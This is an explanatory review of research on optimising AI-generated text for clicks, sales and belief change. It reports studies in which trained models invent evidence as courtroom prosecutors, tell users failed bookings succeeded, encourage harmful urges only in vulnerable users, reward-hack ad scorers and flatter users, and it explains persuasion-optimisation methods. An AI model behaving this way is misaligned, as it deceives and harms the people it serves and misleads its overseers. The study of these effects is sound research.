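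Companies may have little reason to give up that tactic. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a farewell and a reply from an imaginary app. On a 100-point scale, the intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the grabbed arm, 70 after the plea and 43 after the hint. The hint was no different from neutral on this measure, although people rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. The participants were only imagining being users, so real customers might react differently. A later summary of the research, HBS AI Institute's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive manipulative intent.

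De Freitas and colleagues could not determine where the apps' farewells came from. Developers may have written the tactics into the chatbots' instructions, or the models may have picked them up in training.

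## How is an AI system's output optimised for a measured response?

A company that runs a companion app can try several farewells in an automated A/B test, like the one Klenk describes for web pages, and keep the one that keeps users chatting longest. It doesn't need to understand why that farewell works. The company can repeat the test in a loop. In each round, a system generates candidate messages, shows them to observers and measures the response. Software then keeps the most successful candidates, or trains a model to write more like them.

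The aim is to find the message with the highest expected response:

$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid m, o]$$

Here *m* is the message, *o* is what the system knows about the observer, and *R* is the measured response. *R* might be 1 for a purchase and 0 for no purchase, or the number of points an observer's opinion moves. The expectation is the average of *R* over many observers about whom the system knows the same things.

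In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) point out that clicks, users' moods and agreement in conversation could provide quick feedback for training a model.

### How selection favours the omitting message

The invented warranty shop can serve as an example again, with new numbers. Its staff ask a language model for several messages offering the warranty, then connect them to software that shows the better-selling ones to more customers. The honest message gives both the £300 repair price and the 2% failure rate, and 4% of the customers who read it buy the warranty. The omitting message, a shorter version of the same offer, leaves out the failure rate, and 7% buy.

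The shop has 2,000 customers a day. On the first day the software splits them evenly, so the honest message makes 40 sales and the omitting message makes 70. From then on, the software gives each message a share of customers equal to its share of the previous day's sales. The ratio of customers who see the omitting message to those who see the honest one therefore grows by a factor of 7/4 every day.

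| Day | Customers who see the omitting message | Total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 110 |
| 2 | 64% | 118 |
| 4 | 84% | 131 |
| 6 | 94% | 137 |
| 8 | 98% | 139 |

The staff asked for variations, the model wrote them and the software counted sales, without anyone choosing to mislead these customers. A manager who checks the results after a week sees only that sales have risen by about a quarter. If the staff then ask the model for ten variations on the best-selling text, all ten will be based on a text that omits the failure rate.

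The loop works reliably only if each message has enough readers for a real difference in response to be distinguishable from chance. On the first day, the honest message would tie or lead by chance about one time in 500 with 1,000 readers per message, but about one time in five with 100. Comparing messages by rare responses such as purchases therefore takes a large audience, so advertisers often optimise for clicks instead, which are more common.

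### What each method needs and what it can find

The simplest way to shape a model's output is to write instructions in its prompt. This requires no data on how observers responded to past outputs, though a designer may want some to compare prompts. Prompting can only bring out what the model has already learned to do, and only if someone thinks to ask for it.

A stronger method is to generate several answers and choose among them. The model writes, say, 12 replies, a second model predicts how the observer would respond to each, and the software sends the one with the highest score. This second model is a *reward model*, and training it takes a record of messages and the responses they got. The language model itself doesn't change, so the method can't find a reply that the model would never have written. It can, however, make a rare reply common. Suppose the warranty assistant leaves out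 the failure rate in only 10% of its replies, and the reward model always scores those replies highest. The chance that at least one of 12 candidates omits the rate is

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72$$

With 20 candidates it is 0.88. An omission that the assistant would have made one time in ten now reaches most customers.

Fine-tuning on successful exchanges trains a model on conversations that ended in a sale or a large belief shift, and a few thousand may be enough. But the model learns to copy everything in those conversations, including features that had nothing to do with their success. For example, some customers had decided to buy before the chat began, and the assistant's part in those chats may have been ordinary.

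Reinforcement learning on the measured response can take a model furthest from where it started. Each round builds on what earlier rounds favoured, so the model can make discoveries that appear in nobody's examples. Jones and Bergen compare this with programs that learned to play Go better than the researchers who trained them. They suggest that a model could learn arguments that persuade people for reasons its operators can't understand. This training needs a constant supply of scores for new text. Developers usually can't show every draft to real people, so they train against a reward model or a simulated observer.

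### The "levers" study

This order describes how much each method could change in principle. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, that tested how much they change in practice. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The models were instructed to argue for a particular stance on one of 707 issues. Conversations had to last only two exchanges, but on average they lasted seven and took about nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

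A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The researchers then varied the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the participant. Without the change being tested, conversations moved opinions by roughly 7 to 11 points.

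| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
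| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

Model size mattered less than training. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in OpenAI's post-training, and the gap between them was larger than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

The researchers tested eight prompts, including ones that told the model to use stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing. The most effective prompt asked for facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The prompts to appeal to moral values and to draw out the participant's views first did worse than the basic prompt.

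The reward model was a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. It scored at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With the reward model, a small open model moved opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The commercial models gained less, perhaps because their candidate replies were similar, which left less to choose from.

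Fine-tuning on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations produced no clear gain. However, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found a gain in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, in which 835 people read texts on ten American political issues. A model fine-tuned on persuasive arguments changed attitudes more than the same model before that training, by a fairly small 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing.

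The two studies may disagree because they started with different models. Hackenburg and colleagues used models that could already hold a conversation and had instructions to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues used one that they had trained on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests for persuasive text. Such a model probably had more to learn from examples of good arguments. In Dalmiere and colleagues' test, GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, whereas GPT models moved opinions by several points in the larger study, so the test may also have been insensitive.

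### The cost in accuracy

In the "levers" study, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them use more claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. It rated 81% as more accurate than not, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

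The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about two points. Fine-tuning, which hadn't clearly made them more persuasive, raised their accuracy by about five points.

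The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they asked it for facts and evidence as usual. But this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also found no sign that false claims were more persuasive than true ones after accounting for the total number of claims. The false claims may appear because a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of true ones.

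To estimate what someone could achieve by combining all the methods, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations most likely to persuade. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, or nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

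All of this happened in paid surveys. The researchers say it is unclear how many people would choose to sit through a long, fact-heavy political discussion with a chatbot.

### Advertising text trained on clicks

Advertising platforms collect responses continuously, while political opinion surveys are slow and expensive. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a review of the field, describes several earlier attempts to train ad-writing programs on clicks. In one, researchers paired ads from the same group whose click rates differed by more than 10% and trained a program to rewrite the weaker ad as the stronger one.

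*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial at Meta. Facebook's advertisers can type in an ad and ask a language model for alternative wordings. They choose up to five to run, and Meta's software shows the better performers more often. The original model had learned by imitating rewritten ads. Meta's researchers trained a new one, AdLlama, on what Facebook users had clicked.

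They began with old ads that advertisers had run in several wordings with the same picture and the same audience. Any difference in clicks could then be put down to the text. This gave them about 7 million pairs, each with a more and a less successful wording. They trained a reward model to give each text a score *r*, so that the chance of text A getting the higher click rate is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

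If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, for example, it predicts a 73% chance that A will win the comparison. On new pairs, it picked the winner about 57% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to maximise

$$r(m) - \beta \, D(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{original model}) - \alpha \times \text{length}(m)$$

The first term rewards text that should attract clicks. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Tarsney suggested as a measure of the distance between two sets of beliefs. Here it penalises the new model for drifting too far from the original. The last term penalises long ads, which the training otherwise tended to produce. The numbers *β* and *α* set the size of the penalties.

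Even with these penalties, the reward kept rising after the ads had started to get worse. Some became repetitive or irrelevant, probably because the model was exploiting errors in the reward model. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, or overoptimisation. Jiang and colleagues dealt with it by using an earlier version of the model, which they chose with the help of a second reward model and a small number of human raters.

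For ten weeks from February to April 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly assigned to receive suggestions from either AdLlama or the imitation model. They created about 640,000 ad variations. The click rate was roughly 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the imitation model, a relative increase of 6.7%. That estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% range from under 1% to about 13% based on the reported standard error.

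Better wording may explain only part of the increase, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which gave Meta's software more to choose from. The text was in effect selected three times, by reinforcement learning, the advertiser and Facebook's delivery system. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure whether the ads became less accurate. They used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal, but a click is also a poor guide to whether a customer would later think a purchase was a good decision.

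AdLlama learned only from old ads, in a single round. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of its own ads back into training as a next step. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) went further in that direction in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*. They trained a model on live click data from a large shopping platform, giving more weight to pairs of ads with a bigger and more certain difference in clicks, and report significantly higher click rates. *RELATE* (2026) adds the rate at which people go on to buy or sign up, which brings the reward closer to what an advertiser wants.

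### Training against a simulated listener

Few developers have as much click data as Facebook. Those who don't can replace the human observer with a language model playing a character, as El and Zou did with their simulated customers. A simulated person is cheap to run and can have the same conversation thousands of times without tiring.

The character can also supply feedback before the conversation ends. A reward based only on the outcome can show that a ten-exchange conversation failed, but not where it went wrong. In Liu, Shen and colleagues' *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the training software instead measures the listener's apparent beliefs after every turn.

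One language model, the persuader, tries to win agreement to a request, such as getting a senior doctor to adopt a new hospital protocol. Another plays the listener and has a hidden profile that says how it resists. It may be firmly convinced of its view, feel that its identity is under threat, dislike pressure, or be torn. After each of the listener's replies, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and puts three yes-or-no questions to the listener:

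1. Has the persuader understood what worries me?
2. Is the persuader being persuasive?
3. Am I more open to the proposal than before?

The software reads the probabilities that the listener model gives to "yes" and "no", and subtracts one from the other. Each answer therefore lies between −1 and +1. The average of the three is the belief score *B*, and the reward for turn *t* is half the change since the previous turn:

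$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

In an invented example, the belief score starts at −0.9, rises to −0.3, falls to −0.5 after a clumsy remark and then rises to +0.7. The rewards are half of each change: 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6. Training can then favour the turns that raised the score and discourage the one that lowered it, although all three belong to the same conversation. The software deletes the copy after each measurement, so the questions never reach the persuader.

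Liu and colleagues combined these turn-by-turn rewards with a reward for the outcome, ranging from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, and a score from another model for the persuader's strategy. On 120 new scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the same model trained without the turn-by-turn rewards and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best untrained model in the comparison.

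A persuader trained only on the belief rewards won full acceptance in just 19.2% of scenarios, because it made the listener more receptive without getting a decision. Doubling the weight of the belief rewards in the combined reward cut the acceptance rate from 52.5% to 30%. A listener's feelings about a proposal only roughly predict what it will do, so a persuader can improve those feelings without winning acceptance.

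It is less clear how much the persuader discovered for itself. It learned to open with questions and then move on to concrete plans and requests for commitment. Liu and colleagues present this order as learned without explicit instructions, but the persuader's prompt included instructions to "diagnose first" and to ask about concerns before arguing. The model that scored its strategy also rewarded such questions. Training certainly made the persuader better at an approach that people had already outlined.

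### When are simulated people poor stand-ins?

A simulated observer used for training mainly has to rank messages in roughly the order that people would, not reproduce their exact responses. Even frequent errors may do little harm if they are random, since they tend to cancel out over many examples. Meta's reward model was wrong in about 43% of cases and still helped to produce ads that attracted more clicks.

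Systematic errors are more dangerous, because optimisation reinforces replies that exploit them. Suppose the warranty shop trains its assistant on simulated customers who trust any reply that contains a precise figure. The assistant would learn to fill its replies with figures, and simulated sales would rise sharply. Real customers might find these replies tedious and leave. With more training, the gap between the simulated results and the shop's real ones would widen.

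Liu and colleagues' listeners differ from people in ways that could matter here. They are instructed to accept once the persuader has resolved every concern, and to end a conversation that is going in circles. Many people refuse without being able to say why, or agree just to get rid of the person asking. The listeners' answers were also close to a certain yes or no 83% of the time. In conversations with the trained persuader, their average answers rose from near −1 to about +0.7, which is most of the scale, while the people in the "levers" study moved by about 9 points out of 100. The two scales measure different things, but such large swings are a reason for caution about how well these listeners represent human stubbornness.

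Changing the model behind the listener partly tests whether the persuader has just learned the quirks of one model. The persuader had trained only with a listener that ran on Qwen3-14B. On a set of 60 scenarios, it won full acceptance 52% of the time with that listener, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. It beat the untrained persuaders with all three models, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of Qwen3-14B. It may still have learned quirks that all three share. Only an experiment with people could rule this out, and Liu and colleagues haven't run one. Akbulut and colleagues likewise say that tests of manipulation on simulated users are only as informative as the simulations are realistic.

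A simulation is probably most useful for narrow responses for which developers have plenty of human data. The reward model in the "levers" study was also a kind of simulated observer, but its predictions were based on tens of thousands of conversations with real people. Simulations are likely to be worst where the response depends on things a text conversation leaves out, such as the customer's bank balance or a friend who advises against buying. A simulated listener also can't easily check claims, so an invented statistic might work on it as well as a real one.

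### Does it help to know who the observer is?

In the formula, *o* stands for what the system knows about the observer. Using this knowledge to tailor messages helps only if different messages work best on different people. This condition also applies to arguments tailored to each person's weaknesses, which many people worry AI will produce.

Suppose half the warranty shop's customers are anxious and half are cost-conscious, and the shop has two messages. One stresses the repair bill and the other offers a discount. The invented sales rates are:

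| | Anxious | Cost-conscious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the repair bill | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| Everyone sees the discount | 5% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Each group sees its better message | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Each group sees its worse message | 5% | 4% | 4.5% |

Perfect tailoring raises sales from 7% to 8%. If the repair bill had worked best on both groups, tailoring would have gained nothing. Misclassifying customers reduces sales, and with these numbers, if the shop classifies fewer than 71% of them correctly, it would do better to show everyone the repair bill.

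*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best-known evidence for tailoring. Across four studies with 1,788 people, messages that ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychology were more influential than untailored messages. In the opening studies, participants compared pairs of iPhone ads written for opposite personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. More extraverted participants tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts. Results were similar for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Telling participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities made no significant difference.

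This comparison is between a matching ad and a mismatched one, as in the last two rows of the table, which differ by 3.5 points. An advertiser would want to know how much tailoring adds to a good general message, which is 1 point in the table. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested general, matching and mismatched appeals for donations. Mismatched appeals did worse than general ones in both of its studies, while matching appeals beat general ones in only one. Some of the apparent benefit of tailoring may therefore come from how badly mismatched messages do. Matz and colleagues' opening studies also measured which ad people preferred, and preferring an ad doesn't necessarily mean being persuaded by it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which changes to a chatbot's style affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

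Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured changes of opinion in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some of the opponents the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of increasing the participant's agreement with its side than a human opponent without it.

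That figure combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the personal details, but Dalmiere and colleagues treated it as the effect of personalisation when planning their experiment. GPT-4 without the details had odds 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the details alone raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49%. The evidence for this increase is weak (P = 0.04), with only 150 debates in each of the two conditions. Human debaters did slightly worse when they received the same details, though this too could be due to chance.

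Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants and found a much smaller effect. They put the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal details, and gave such details to the reward model. Together these methods added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, or about 5%. No single method added more than one point.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as personalisation. A message written for an introvert, an argument aimed at a 40-year-old Republican and a reply to someone's stated reasons use different information, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that such differences could explain some of the conflicting results. The results also depend on what personalised messages are compared with. In a conversation, even a chatbot that starts with no information can respond to the participant's objections, so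 giving it a profile may add little. Salvi and colleagues found a larger effect even though they also used conversations, but their GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at each stage of the debate, which left it less room to adapt.

The 0.43-point estimate is the most reliable for political conversations, because it comes from by far the largest sample and from several methods. It's harder to apply to adverts, where the observer reads a single message and can't reply. Earlier work on written political messages doesn't settle whether personalisation works there. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring such messages to people's demographics, but in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they denied having shown that personalisation doesn't work, and said they expected later experiments with better models or methods to find an effect. Hackenburg's larger study then found a real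 but small effect, and a campaign could gain about five times as much by telling its chatbot to use more facts.

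## Does optimising for a response produce deception that nobody asked for?

A company that rewards a model for sales or changed opinions leaves the model free to get them in any way that works. In the "levers" study, the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, although the main aim was to persuade. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in a setting where false claims are easy to recognise.

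### The courtroom experiment

The researchers used records of criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court. Each of their 1,221 cases has a description of the charge and a fixed list of evidence. One language model plays the prosecutor, who can read the list. Another plays a juror, who knows only the charge and what the prosecutor presents. The prosecutor makes three speeches, and after each one the juror gives its reasons and a probability that the defendant is guilty. Because the list contains all the evidence, anyone can check whether the prosecutor has invented something.

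Nobody told the prosecutor to lie. Its instructions were to reveal the evidence most likely to secure a conviction, and to be honest about what it presented. But the reward it earned in training was

$$r = (\mu_3 - \mu_0) + 0.1\, r_f$$

Here *μ*₀ is the probability of guilt the juror assigns at the start and *μ*₃ is the probability after the third speech, so the first term is the belief shift. The second term is a small bonus for putting the reply in the required format, and neither term depends on whether the speeches are true.

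The prosecutors were two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the juror was a larger model from the same family. A neutral juror started at 0.5, while a stubborn one started at 0.1 and was instructed to demand overwhelming proof. Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors on 1,121 cases and tested them on the other 100.

The model that played the juror also audited the speeches for 42 persuasion strategies. The researchers classed 31 as acceptable, including logical argument and storytelling, and 11 as "misaligned". Some of the 11 distort the facts, for instance by inventing evidence or misquoting a witness. Others coerce the juror, for instance by dictating the probability the juror should hold or misstating the burden of proof. A claim counted as fabricated only if it added a specific, checkable fact, such as a document, a date or a named person, that was missing from both the evidence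 and the case description. Human annotators who reviewed the audit of 30 games agreed with 95% of its verdicts, though seeing those verdicts first may have raised the figure.

Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. With the stubborn juror, the average belief shift rose to 0.86 after 100 training steps, from 0.49 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one. A shift of 0.86 takes the juror's belief from 10% to 96%. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The smaller model invented evidence in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one.

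One case concerns two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first speech, the juror put the chance of guilt at 45% and pointed out that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In its next speech, the trained prosecutor cited two items that were not in the evidence. The first was a handwritten note by one of the defendants that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." The second was surveillance video from the pub where the men had met, although the trial took place no later than 1913, before such video existed.

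The effect carried over to tasks the models had never trained on. Wei and colleagues had them play a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, and a nutritionist advising a patient. Both models made substantially more false claims after the courtroom training, and the larger model made more than twice as many as before.

### Why the reward favoured invention

The training software has the prosecutor attempt each case several times, then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stubborn juror hears two attempts at one case. The first argues from the real evidence and brings the juror to 0.6. The second adds a made-up confession and brings the juror to 0.9. Leaving out the format bonus, the rewards are

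$$0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5 \qquad\qquad 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$$

The average is 0.65, so training makes the made-up confession more likely and the honest speech less likely, even though the speech worked quite well. If both had brought the juror to 0.9, they would have earned the same reward, and training would not have discouraged the confession.

The basic problem with an outcome-only reward is that a false argument is rewarded as much as a sound one if it moves the observer equally far, and more if it moves the observer further. The courtroom probably makes this worse, because a prosecutor with a weak case and a doubtful juror has only a few true pieces of evidence to present but can always invent more.

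Honest strategies were rewarded too. Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 games played under different instructions and measured how strongly each of the 42 strategies was associated with a larger belief shift. They adjusted for how easy each case was to win and how persuasive each model and instruction was in general. Misrepresentation, coercing the juror's belief and false information had some of the strongest positive associations, but logical appeals and "anchoring" (setting an early reference point) were also associated with larger shifts.

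The reward neither required the prosecutors to lie nor gave them a reason to prefer honesty. A model that found enough good honest arguments might have done well. The analysis can't show how well honest arguments would do alone, because one speech can use several strategies. If a prosecutor invents a confession and then reasons carefully from it, the speech uses both false information and a logical appeal, and both strategies get credit for the result.

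### Lies or mistakes?

Small models often make things up by accident, so a fabricated claim isn't necessarily a lie. To test whether the prosecutors' fabrications were lies, Wei and colleagues collected false claims that each model had made at the start, middle and end of training. They then asked versions of the model from the same three points whether each claim was a true fact about the case. In one test, they gave the model only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, they put the model back in the middle of the trial, where the judge interrupted with the question and required a truthful answer.

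Claims from late in training were easier to recognise as false, which suggests that the fabrications had become more blatant. But given the same claims, later versions of the model accepted more of them as true. All versions made more errors during the trial than when they answered outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrications were mistakes, since the models often couldn't recognise them as fabrications even when asked directly.

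Alternatively, the trained prosecutor may have answered wrongly in the courtroom test because it was still arguing its case. It had learned to say whatever moved the court towards conviction, and telling the judge that an invented note is real does that. This explanation works less well for the test outside the trial, where errors also increased with training.

The distinction affects whether to call the model a liar. Thormann's definition of strategic deception requires something like a belief that the claim is false. The stolen-clothes case looks strategic in one respect, because the prosecutor supplied a confession just after the juror remarked that there wasn't one. But the prosecutor's private reasoning described the note as a real find.

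The distinction between lying and making a mistake matters less to the juror and to anyone deciding how to train a model. The survey *AI Deception* separates deception from hallucination, the production of false or nonsensical content, partly because the system gains nothing from the listener's response to a hallucination. That reason does not hold here, because a prosecutor that invents a witness by mistake and wins a conviction gets the same reward as one that lies. Training then makes similar mistakes more likely, so a random error can become a regular one without the model ever representing it as false.

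### What earlier studies had found

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings like those chatbot users give, which is closer to everyday use. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had trained to be safe. In most settings, the same model also simulated the users.

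In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see this. They gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges, such as the urge to take drugs. They approved of replies that encouraged these urges, so the chatbot learned to give such replies.

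Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The background text about these users suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in this small group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues report that the effect didn't depend on telling the model these users were gullible.

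A model gets good ratings from both groups only if it treats them differently, because encouraging everyone loses the approval of 98% of users and encouraging no one loses the approval of the vulnerable 2%. This behaviour is hard to catch. A random sample of 100 users would contain about two from the vulnerable group, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the model that did this and the original. The small average effects of personalisation on political opinions are little evidence about this kind of risk, since an average effect can be small even when the effect on a few people is large.

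In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models that answered questions about long texts or wrote computer programs. RLHF usually means training a model against a reward model that imitates human judgments, but for programs the reward was based on passing two simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

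After training, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were barely more accurate. On one version of the question-answering task, the evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The trained model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

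These results were influential because they seemed to show ordinary training producing models that mislead real people, but they are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had himself led the study of user feedback with Williams. The evaluators in the original study may well have been misled, but it is no longer clear that correctly implemented training would have produced the models that misled them.

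### Sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou asked what happens when models compete for an audience. Besides the sales pitches, they had models write campaign statements for real political candidates and social media posts about news articles, with simulated voters and readers as the judges. The models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of them also trained on the audience's written comments, which is the method behind these figures:

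| Content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Most of these changes are modest, and one is the opposite of what the theory predicts, since Llama became more popular with social media users while spreading less disinformation. El and Zou's examples of disinformation include a post that changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78, the figure in the article, to 80, which is false but hardly a scheme to deceive.

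The paper's best-known figures make the pattern look neater than it is, because they come from two different training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members using age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average. This fits the view that training reinforces whatever works on a particular audience, which may or may not be a falsehood.

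### The flattering ChatGPT update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem that reached the public in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

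OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. In an earlier statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, and they liked it. But that test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that training had used as a reward. If a model has learned to win good ratings by flattering people, a test that counts good ratings will make it look like an improvement. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company released it anyway. OpenAI has since said that it will let such concerns block a release even when the numbers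 look good.

This episode involved real users and a large commercial model, unlike most of the experiments, but it is weaker evidence in other ways. Ratings were one reward among several, OpenAI changed other things at the same time, and it hasn't published a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. Flattery also isn't always deceptive, although telling someone that a bad plan is brilliant usually is.

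### Would real people fall for it?

The juror in the courtroom experiment was unusually easy to deceive because its instructions said that the prosecutor might hold back evidence, but that anything the prosecutor revealed was true. A real juror would ask to see the confession, or at least question the surveillance video.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's averaging argument implies that if 10% of the defendants were guilty, a rational juror who understood how the prosecutor worked would end with an average probability of guilt of 10%, whatever the prosecutor did. The trained models raised this juror's average to 96%. Part of that gap may reflect the starting figure, which Wei and colleagues imposed on the juror and which may have been far too low for these cases. Still, a prosecutor gains a lot by inventing exhibits when the juror believes all of them.

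Tests with a juror that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave similar patterns, so the prosecutors hadn't just learned the weaknesses of one juror model. But both juror models were playing the same trusting character. In the "levers" study, selecting replies with a reward model built from real people's reactions in conversation lowered the open models' accuracy by only about two percentage points. This method didn't retrain the models, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result suggests that the sixfold rise in fabrication depends heavily on the juror.

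El and Zou tested one of their trained models, a Llama model, on people. Shown pairs of product descriptions, participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56%), close to the advantage it had with simulated customers. Training on a simulated audience can therefore produce text that also works on people. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% before training to about 2.6% after, which is far too small an increase to explain the preference. In this case, the deception looks like a by-product of training that contributed little to sales.

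For some tasks, however, it is realistic to assume a trusting observer. A customer whose chatbot says that her flight is booked has no reason to doubt it, and may give it a thumbs-up long before she gets to the airport and learns that she has no booking. The risk is greatest where people can't check a claim before they respond, and a fixed reward for the response doesn't reflect what they discover later.

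### Would larger models do the same?

Larger models make fewer accidental errors and may find more good arguments, so they might invent less. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-14B, and Williams and colleagues found it in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Both studies used models much smaller than the largest current ones.

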